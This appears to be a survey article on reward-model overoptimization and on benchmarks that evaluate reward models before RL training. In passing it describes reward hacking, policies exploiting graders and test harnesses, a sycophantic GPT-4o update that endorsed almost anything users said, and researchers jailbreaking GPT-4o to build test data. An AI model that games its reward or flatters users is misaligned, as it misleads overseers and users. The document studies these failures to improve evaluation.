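# Evaluating Objectives Before Optimization: Reward-Model Benchmarks and Predictors of Overoptimization

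## Proxy objectives, optimization pressure and what counts as a forecast

Developers train many AI systems, including large language models, to maximize a number that stands in for what people want. This number, the proxy reward, may come from a model of human preferences, a rubric that another model applies, or a program that checks whether an answer is right. The true reward is the quality the designer cares about, which usually nobody can measure on every output. The two rewards tend to agree at first, but under hard optimization the proxy reward can keep rising while the true reward falls. Researchers call this stage overoptimization.

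In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control, and "Goodhart's law" now covers any measure that becomes less reliable after becoming a target. In AI training, the practical problem is whether a designer can tell beforehand how much optimization pressure a proxy will withstand. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave the need for such predictions as a reason for measuring overoptimization.

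### From comparisons to a score

The best-studied proxy is the reward model, which learns from comparisons between responses to give each response a score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built one for summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Hired labellers read a post and two candidate summaries and picked the one they thought was better, and the team collected 64,832 of these comparisons. The team then took a language model that could already summarize, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained the model to score the labeller's choice higher.

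A statistical model from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, supplies the link between numbers and choices. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, use it in a form equivalent to

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,\,y_1) - R(x,\,y_2))}}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, and $R$ is the score. Only the gap between the scores matters. With a gap of zero the formula gives each response a 50% chance of winning; a gap of one gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a gap of three gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the labellers' recorded choices come out as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, so a score means something only relative to other scores.

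Some of the gap between proxy and true reward exists before optimization. The labels are noisy. Stiennon's labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Comparisons also record which response won but not by how much. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Type A actions are worth 1, and evaluators always recognize this. Type B actions are worth 10, but evaluators recognize this only 40% of the time and otherwise value them at 0. A wins most comparisons, although the evaluators' own ratings average 4 for B and 1 for A.

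### Two ways to maximize it

The policy is the model whose outputs are being optimized. The simplest way to get higher-scoring outputs from it is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the top one. Increasing $n$ makes the selection stricter without changing the policy.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (in much of this literature proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely, over and over. Most developers do not maximize the score alone. The usual objective, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, is

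$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \,\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting policy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. Stiennon and colleagues had two reasons for the second term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind the reward model saw in its own training, where its scores deserve the most trust.

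KL divergence, the quantity inside that penalty, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how many times likelier each response is under the new policy than under the starting policy, taking the logarithm of that ratio and averaging it over responses sampled from the new policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of sampling from the starting policy until a response falls in a chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the set's original probability, so it is about 4.6 nats for a set that had a probability of 1%.

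For best-of-n there is a well-known formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Best-of-4 comes to $1.386 - 0.75$, or about 0.64 nats. Best-of-1,000 comes to 5.9 and best-of-60,000 to 10.0, so this kind of optimization pressure builds slowly as the number of samples grows. In OpenAI's summarization work, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective started to fall. Matching that by selection alone would have required about 60,000 responses per prompt.

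Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence and in general not equal to it, which much of the literature had missed. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which the reward favours. Best-of-4 returns the other output only when all four draws produce it, which happens one time in sixteen. The exact divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As $n$ grows, the exact value never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is accurate when every output is so improbable that $n$ draws almost never repeat one, which is usually true of paragraphs of free text but not of yes-or-no answers.

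KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of optimization pressure, meaning how hard someone is maximizing the proxy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and they advise against using KL to compare the two. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without changing either score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL. KL works well as a measure within a single method.

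### A reward model that likes long answers

Suppose labellers compare answers between 50 and 200 words long, and in that range longer answers are better because they say more. A reward model that learns "longer is better" will rank these pairs well. Best-of-4 sampling will pick longer and mostly better answers, so proxy and true reward will rise together. Reinforcement learning can push the policy to produce answers well beyond that range. At 600 words, the score still rises with length, but the added words are padding. The training comparisons included no answers that long, so they could not correct the score there.

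Singhal and colleagues looked for this pull in real reward models. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions with human preference labels, PPO increased the average answer length from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bucket. Only 2% of the gain in score remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a synthetic dialogue set and 53% on technical questions from StackExchange. They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. When they rebalanced the comparisons so that length no longer predicted which answer was preferred,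 a new WebGPT reward model reached 52.6% accuracy, barely above chance, compared with 61.5% for the ordinary one.

This is not yet overoptimization in the strict sense, because the simulated judges rated the answers as improved. However, those judges were language models that may have favored longer answers, and the policies were small (7 billion parameters). Length also doesn't always explain the gain. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for it, human preference for their summaries dropped by only about five points, and people still chose the larger model's summaries over the human-written references roughly 65% of the time. Detecting the point where quality starts to fall requires a second score hidden from the optimizer. Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward for this, and saw it rise and then fall while the proxy reward kept rising.

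Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on held-out ones, so a held-out set reveals overfitting. An overoptimized policy gets high proxy scores even on new prompts, because it has become better at earning those scores. Testing it on more prompts with the same reward model therefore won't reveal overoptimization.

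### Four ways a proxy gives way

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the ways a proxy can fail under optimization into four types. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise, so the selected outputs are worse than their proxy scores suggest. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, which breaks the correlation between them. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the proxy for its own aims and makes it unreliable.

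The types differ a lot in how far ahead one can see them. Take the regressional type in its simplest form, where the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise and both follow a normal distribution. The expected gain in true reward is then the gain in proxy reward times

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. The true reward still rises, and a designer who knew the variances could calculate the shortfall in advance. Gao and colleagues point out that noise of this kind cannot make the gold reward fall. They attribute the downturn mostly to extremal Goodhart, which is much harder to predict, and use the long answers as their illustration. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the two types to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as involving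 a sharp change in behaviour as optimization gets stronger, often with little sign of it beforehand. Data from the ordinary range may not contain the information needed to predict that change.

The adversarial type is an even bigger problem for extrapolating a curve. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their trends might not hold once models could. Lambert's course now describes models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

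### Why not simply try it?

Casper and colleagues observed early on that people mostly use reward models when they do not have the true reward, so they usually cannot evaluate a reward model directly by comparing its scores with the true reward. Instead, they have to evaluate it indirectly, by training a policy on it and having people judge what the policy writes.

Judging a reward model by the policy trained on it is expensive and noisy, and the result also depends on the learning algorithm, the network, the amount of compute and many other settings. A bad policy may result from a bad objective or a badly tuned run, while a good one may mean that the objective is sound or that the optimizer was too weak to exploit its flaws. When Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward, training in several settings failed to raise the reward at all, and such a run reveals very little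 about whether the new objective was any good. Casper and colleagues add that the final evaluation relies on human approval, the same signal the reward model learned from, so an answer that fooled the labellers will probably fool the evaluators too. They class the whole problem as "tractable", which seems fair for the cost and noise but optimistic for the shared reliance on human approval.

### Forecasting, monitoring, diagnosis

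A forecast here is a prediction that is fixed before the optimization it concerns and then checked on a run or objective that wasn't used to make it. *SimHack* (2026) uses a strict version of this definition for reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward without serving the intended goal. The forecast must predict the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs show hacking. It can draw on earlier runs, but it must be complete before the target run starts. The same starting policy can begin hacking at very different times under different training recipes, so a forecast about an objective is always partly a forecast about how a policy will be trained on it.

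Monitoring starts once the run is under way. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) computes a score on checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Checkpoints that were hacking less than 5% of the time but had a high score hacked 37% of the time twenty steps later. Checkpoints that were already hacking 15 to 30% of the time but had a low score reached only 25%. The score gives a useful early warning, but only after developers have paid for part of the run and the objective has begun to shape the model.

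On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o endorse almost anything users told it, and it withdrew the update three days later. Offline tests had looked good and trial users had preferred the new version, though some expert testers had said that it felt off. By Lambert's account, a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main rewards. This explanation is convincing, but nobody had it in time to prevent the damage.

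Three questions sort the proposed measures.

1. Could someone have computed it before the optimization began?
2. Has anyone checked it on runs or objectives that were not used to build it? A formula with a few free coefficients will fit curves that already exist, and the fit alone is weak evidence about the next curve.
3. Does it need a gold reward? Experimenters can appoint a large reward model, or a set of checkable answers, to play the part of the truth. A designer with a new objective generally has no such thing, and would be optimizing it directly if one existed.

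Few measures pass all three cleanly. Gao and colleagues settled on a formula for best-of-n after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then ran the experiment out to $n = 60{,}000$ and called the result a true advance prediction. They are right about the timing, at least between 6 and 10 nats. But the formula's coefficients came from milder optimization of the same kind of reward model, and every point on the curve required the gold score. By contrast, accuracy on held-out human comparisons, which reward-model benchmarks measure, is available before any training run and needs labels but no gold reward. That leaves the second question, whether higher accuracy goes with a better final policy.

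## How reward-model benchmarks are built and scored

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and responses, with the better response to each prompt already labelled. The reward model scores every response, and its result is the share of cases in which it scores the better response higher. The same reward model can get 84% on one benchmark and 62% on another, depending on who wrote the responses, who labelled them and how the benchmark counts a success.

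### From a prompt to a score

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. The correct response explains in one sentence that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. A second response changes only "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the sentence false. A third repeats the false sentence and adds a clause about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is. URM-LLaMa-3-8B, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored the three responses 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66.

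A benchmark turns such scores into wins and losses. It pairs the better response (the "chosen" one) with a worse one (the "rejected" one) and computes

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[R(x_i, y_i^{\text{chosen}}) > R(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}})\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. The correct sentence beats the second response and loses to the third, so the accuracy on these two pairs is 50%, the same as for a coin toss. One minus the accuracy estimates the selection error, the probability that a proxy prefers the worse of two outputs, for pairs like the ones in the set.

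The formula does not account for the size of the gap. The first pair, a win by 0.01, counts as much as a win by three points, even though under the Bradley-Terry model a gap of 0.01 means that a labeller is only slightly more likely than not to prefer the correct response.

Some models on these leaderboards do not output a score directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Evaluators can derive a score for a response by dividing its probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model and taking the logarithm. When Liu and colleagues left the starting model out of this calculation, the accuracy of a DPO model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data fell from 62.1% to 54.4%. Evaluators can also test a general-purpose language model as a judge by asking it to name the best of the candidate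 responses.

### Pairs with a known winner

Developers used to test reward models mainly on held-out human comparisons, where disagreement between labellers limits accuracy to between 60 and 70%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, wanted pairs with a definite reason to prefer one response, such as a bug or a wrong fact, so that a good reward model should get every pair right. They assembled 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response that people had verified, in four sections:

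- Chat has 358 open-ended requests from two existing chatbot tests.
- Chat Hard has 456 trickier ones, including rejected responses that read well but answer a slightly different prompt.
- Safety has 740. Some call for a refusal, and others only sound dangerous and call for an answer.
- Reasoning has 1,431. The math problems pair a reference solution with a model's wrong one, and the programming tasks pair working code with buggy code in six languages.

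The final score is a weighted average of four main sections and a fifth section of older human-preference data, which gets half weight. The best open model in 2024, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the main sections and 74.3 on the older data, for a final score of 89.0.

Many of the pairs were easy because a strong model had written the chosen response and a weak one the rejected response. In 100 of the Chat pairs, for example, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response and Alpaca 7B the rejected one. Eighteen of the twenty best open models scored above 90% on Chat, while their scores on Chat Hard ranged from 47% to 77%. Liu and colleagues object that a reward model can choose correctly in such easy pairs by recognizing the stronger model's style. The same objection seems to apply to the math pairs, since a person wrote one solution and a model the other.

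RM-Bench removes most of that clue by having GPT-4o write both responses. For chat prompts, the team used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's training) to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked both versions. For math and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect answer per prompt, using reference answers and unit tests to check them. Authorship still differs for the 284 harmful requests among the 1,327 prompts, because GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers. Reward models scored highest on safety, possibly because of this difference, though refusals may simply be easy to recognize.

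GPT-4o then produced three versions of every response: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the correct response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the "easy" comparisons the correct response is more elaborate in style, in the "normal" ones the styles match, and in the "hard" ones the wrong response is more elaborate.

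The best model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard math and code comparisons it scored only 28.4% and 30.7%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so elaborate style was outweighing correctness. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a DPO model, scored higher on hard comparisons (69.4%) than on easy ones (57.5%), which suggests that it had the opposite bias, toward plainer answers.

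Some developers had tried to solve this by training reward models to score correctness and verbosity separately. Liu and colleagues tested one of these models, Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, and found that its correctness score separated right from wrong responses only in the safety domain. In math and code, the scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily.

### Three ways to count the same scores

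Later benchmarks often include several wrong answers per prompt, and then the counting rule matters a great deal. Suppose a benchmark has four prompts, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. A weak model wrote the first wrong answer, and the other two contain subtle errors. A reward model gives these (invented) scores:

| Prompt | Right answer | Weak model's answer | Subtle error 1 | Subtle error 2 | Pairs won |
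|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2 of 3 |
| C | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2 of 3 |
| D | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2 of 3 |

A benchmark with one rejected response per prompt (1:1 accuracy) that used only the weak model's answers would give this reward model 100%. Its average accuracy over all twelve pairs is 75%. Best-of-four accuracy requires the right answer to outscore all three wrong ones, which happens only for prompt A, so the result is 25%. Random scores would also give 25%, because each of the four answers would be equally likely to score highest.

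The average over pairs doesn't determine the best-of-four result. A reward model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly can score anywhere from 25% on best-of-four, if its mistakes are spread over many prompts, to 75%, if they are concentrated in a few. At 90% of pairs, the range is 70% to 90%. Best-of-four is closer to best-of-n sampling, where a single overrated wrong answer is enough to make the selection wrong.

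### Real requests and real mistakes

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses both counting rules. To cover a wider range of situations than earlier benchmarks, it takes most of its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The set covers 37 scenarios for helpfulness, from translation to role play, and 12 for harmlessness, such as privacy and self-harm. Fourteen language models of very different strength wrote the responses. According to the paper's appendix, the benchmark contains 17,131 pairs and 3,786 lists in which one winner has to beat at least two losers.

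GPT-4 supplied the labels. For each request, it listed up to five features a good answer should have, then graded each response from 1 to 5 by how many of those features the response contained. Two responses with different grades form a pair if the gap is below 2.5, which excludes the most obvious cases. The harmlessness pairs compare more than refusal with compliance, since one safe answer can be better than another.

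Three people who compared a sample of the pairs for Zhou and colleagues agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. The best judge on helpfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched GPT-4's labels on 83.8% of pairs. At that level, further gains may reflect similarity to GPT-4 more than human preferences.

Scores fell when the best response had to beat every other response in a list instead of just one. GPT-4o, the overall leader, went from 81.5% on helpfulness pairs to 63.9% on lists. Zhou and colleagues report an average decline of 17.5%, which their leaderboard shows is in percentage points. They also found a correlation of −0.57 between the top ten reward models' rankings on helpfulness and harmlessness. Models that ranked higher on one tended to rank lower on the other, which an overall score can hide.

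Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, use no AI labels. They also object to planted errors, because the mistakes a reward model scores during training are mostly ones the policy made itself. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has a human-preference part and a correctness part.

The human-preference part contains 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes come from 6,120 people, and the answers come from 20 models and span more than 121 languages. Because the site keeps collecting votes, researchers can draw a new set when the old one is out of date.

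For the correctness part, the team took questions from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. Four models answered their questions 32 times each, producing 81,760 responses to 2,555 prompts. The team marked the answers right or wrong using each test's checking method. They generally dropped prompts that a model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, because such prompts give a reward model too few right or wrong answers to compare.

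Because every prompt has 32 answers rather than a pair, Frick and colleagues could calculate how often the answer with the highest proxy reward among $n$ samples was correct, for each $n$ from 1 to 32. A sound reward model should do better as $n$ grows. On the programming questions, many reward models improved at first and then got worse, which is overoptimization on a small scale within a fixed data set. PPE records both the highest rate of correct answers and the rate at $n = 32$, and the difference between them measures the decline.

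Picking the correct answer from two written by the same model was hard. The best reward model averaged 69% over the five tests, and no model scored above 63% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A naive verbosity baseline averaged 46% and scored 31% on programming.

### One right answer among four

Most earlier benchmarks took their prompts from the same public tests that developers use to evaluate finished policies, so when a reward model's score agrees with the policy's score, part of the agreement may come from the shared questions. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *RewardBench 2*. About 70% of its prompts are unreleased questions from real users, and the team checked all the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used tests.

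The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and the labels come from a different procedure in each:

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong | How the team settled the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | A factual error | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | A program checked the rule |
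| Math | 183 | The result is incorrect | Majority vote among models, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | It wrongly complies or refuses | GPT-4o with a rubric, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question | Known from how the team generated it |
| Ties | 102 | It is not among several valid answers | Written and checked by hand |

For the factuality labels, GPT-4o first labeled each answer as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had to pick the accurate answer out of four, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. This filtering makes the labels cleaner but probably also removes some of the hardest cases.

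In a side experiment with 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on. A benchmark with answers from only one model would therefore give an advantage to reward models built on it, so the team used answers from 20 models and some written by humans. In the instruction-following domain, however, all four answers to a prompt come from one model, so that the answer that obeys the rule isn't also better or worse because a different model wrote it.

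Five of the domains use best-of-four accuracy. Ties is scored differently because its questions have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. It is the only domain in which the size of the gap between scores counts. Every right answer should outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "violet" 4.2 and "brown" 3.9. The order is correct, but the 0.8 between the two right answers exceeds the 0.3 between "violet" and "brown". Reinforcement learning on this reward would push the policy towards "red" more strongly than away from "brown".

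The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one instruction-following prompt counts about three times as much as one Focus prompt. The instruction-following domain has only 160 prompts, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about four points, and small differences between models in that domain mean little.

Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the counting rule, as the invented example showed. Malik and colleagues also ran five evaluations on reward models they had trained themselves. The two below are a strong model and one from a group that they deliberately made weak by flipping preference labels in the training data.

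| Evaluation | Score from guessing | Strong reward model | Spoiled reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50 | 83.7 | 67.9 |
| RM-Bench | 50 | 69.1 | 56.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | about 25 | 68.5 | 41.4 |
| PPE, human preferences | 50 | 61.8 | 62.2 |
| PPE, correctness | 50 | 61.6 | 54.5 |

The strong model scores about the same on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, but guessing gives 50 on RM-Bench and about 25 on RewardBench 2. The model therefore covers 38% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score on RM-Bench, and 58% on RewardBench 2. On the human votes, the spoiled model did slightly better than the strong one. Across all 17 reward models in this comparison, the five evaluations had correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 with one another. The correlations are this high partly because the deliberately bad models widen the range of scores.

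### Rewording the input

Ordinary benchmarks test whether a reward model ranks two responses correctly. Transformation tests check whether it still does so after a change that shouldn't matter. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues built *reWordBench* (2025) by altering RewardBench items in ways that preserve the meaning, or at least which response is better. The changes include typos, paraphrases, and edits tailored to code, math and safety prompts. A reward model that ranked the original pair correctly only because of incidental wording may rank the altered pair incorrectly.

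In the Schrödinger example, the correct sentence won by 0.01. An edit that lowered its score by more than that would turn the win into a loss, even if neither sentence's meaning changed.

All the top RewardBench models that the *reWordBench* team tested were brittle under small edits of this kind. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which reused the test, describes the drops in accuracy as large. Language models wrote some of the paraphrases, and the team checked only a small sample by hand, so some of the lost accuracy may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. Wu and colleagues also trained reward models with an added regularization term, which made the models' scores more consistent under these edits.

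### Scores in 2026

RM-Bench has gone from very hard to nearly solved in two years. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces recent scores for several reward models and adds its own model, which is based on Gemma 2 9B and trained in the standard way on an open preference dataset.

| Reward model | Average | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 97.6 |
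| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 86.5 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 70.1 | 85.7 | 91.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (the 2024 leader) | 70.1 | 46.6 | 74.7 | 89.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B with ordinary training (2026) | 66.9 | 42.4 | 70.6 | 87.6 |

The best model now gets 93.5% of the hard comparisons right, so the style bias of 2024 was not an inherent limit of reward models. But the bias hasn't gone away, since the newly trained Gemma model still does worse than chance on hard comparisons. The high scores may also partly reflect familiarity with the benchmark. RM-Bench takes its prompts from well-known public tests, and Malik and colleagues saw signs that outside developers had tuned their models to the original RewardBench.

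RewardBench 2 leaves more room for improvement. The highest score in the 2025 paper was 84.1, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 92.8 on RM-Bench. It scored 98.4 on Focus but only 66.3 on precise instruction following. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 79.5 overall and had the best math score, 89.8. Smaller judges do much worse. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B scored 80.4 on the original RewardBench but 55.8 on RewardBench 2 without the Ties domain. It scored 26.7 on precise instruction following, about what guessing would give.

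Researchers still use these sets. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses RewardBench 2 and RMB, and *AdaJudge* (2026) uses RM-Bench. Both also use JudgeBench, a set of 620 response pairs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with one objectively correct answer. More specialized benchmarks cover other languages, agents that operate websites, and answers based on retrieved documents. PRMBench (2025) tests process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution instead of only the finished answer.

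### Outputs that only optimization produces

Every response in these sets existed before anyone optimized a policy against the reward model under test. A policy trained against that model learns to write text the model scores highly, which may be unlike any response in the set. Two reward models that rank all the benchmark's pairs the same way get the same accuracy, even if one gives huge scores to an odd kind of text that appears in none of the pairs.

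A fixed set of test responses can easily miss a rare flaw. Suppose a policy starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a kind of bad answer that the reward model greatly overrates. The five best-of-four domains of RewardBench 2 contain 7,052 responses. If that policy had written all of them, there would be about an even chance that none was this kind of answer, and a single case would barely change the score. Yet a policy that learned to write only such answers would have moved just $\log 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats, from its starting point, slightly less than the 10 or so nats at which OpenAI's summarization policies began to get worse.

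PPE comes closest to the conditions of optimization because it has 32 answers per prompt, from which the ones a reward model scores highest can be selected. Frick and colleagues consider the resulting shift very similar to that of reinforcement learning. By the usual formula, however, best-of-32 gives a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats, and the flaw in this example would appear among the 32 answers for only about one prompt in 300.

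Benchmark datasets also become outdated. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of their generation wrote many of the answers in RewardBench 2, and newer policies make different mistakes. Fresh responses would help, but they would still come from policies that other reward models had shaped. The benchmarks don't measure on-policy accuracy, which is how often a reward model correctly ranks pairs of the current policy's own responses. Measuring it requires sampling and labelling new responses as the policy changes, and the later responses don't exist until someone has started training against that reward model.

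## Whether benchmark scores predict the trained model's quality

A benchmark score helps a designer choose a reward model only if higher-scoring reward models train better policies. Early evidence against this link came from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which compared ways of learning from preferences. According to Malik and colleagues, it found that reward models with different benchmark accuracy performed about equally well in PPO.

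Four later studies measured the relation in more detail. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used one reward model as the ground truth for another. Frick and colleagues had people vote on the trained policies, and Malik and colleagues ran standard tests on their trained policies. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared sixteen ways of building the benchmark.

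| Study | Reward models | Optimizer | Outcome | Relation to the benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, forming 90 pairs | Best-of-n | Gain in gold reward | Correlation 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, forming 90 pairs | PPO | Gain in gold reward | Correlation 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 12,190 human votes | Correlation 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven standard tests | Correlation 0.87 |
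| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine standard tests | Weak among good reward models |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 | Best-of-n | Degree of overoptimization | r² from 0.03 to 0.94, by design |
| Kim and colleagues | 10 and 9, for two policies | PPO | Mathematics problems | r² of 0.83 for one of the best designs |

The correlations here are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. They range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The squared correlation, r², is the share of the variation in outcomes that the line accounts for, so a correlation of 0.64 leaves about 59% of the variation unexplained.

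### Similar accuracy, different policies

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels in each one's training data. Each reward model then served as the gold reward for the other nine, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy against the gold reward on RewardBench and then optimized a policy against the proxy.

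Their outcome measure compares this policy with one optimized directly against the gold reward under the same settings:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold reward and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy averages 1.0, the policy trained on the gold reward reaches 3.0, and the policy trained on the proxy reaches 2.0. The ratio is 0.5, because training on the proxy produced half the gain of training on the gold reward. If the policy trained on the proxy ended at 0.5, below its starting point, the ratio would be −0.25.

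More accurate proxies delivered more of the gain, but policies could differ a lot even when their proxies were almost equally accurate. The relation was weaker for PPO than for best-of-n, which Wen and colleagues attribute to best-of-n being more local and stable. They also measured how highly the most accurate proxy's policy ranked, by averaging one divided by its rank. This average would be 1 if the policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. It was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO.

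They had a theoretical reason to expect something tidier. In the simplest regressional case, where the proxy's only fault is normally distributed noise, accuracy fixes the share $s$ of the proxy's gain that is real. Wen and colleagues solved the relation numerically, but it has a closed form:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{s}}{180^\circ}$$

At 75% accuracy, half of the apparent gain is real, compared with 21% at 65% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy. Under these assumptions, two reward models with equal accuracy would lose the same share of their gains, but the actual results contained clear outliers. With one reward model as gold, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stricter, while with another as gold, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy. Accuracy therefore seems to reflect the noise in a reward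 model fairly well, but not the sharper failures described by Manheim and Garrabrant's other types of Goodhart's law.

Using test responses from the policy that the reward model will train didn't consistently make benchmark scores more predictive. Compared with RewardBench's original responses, it raised the Spearman correlation (which compares rankings instead of values) from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n.

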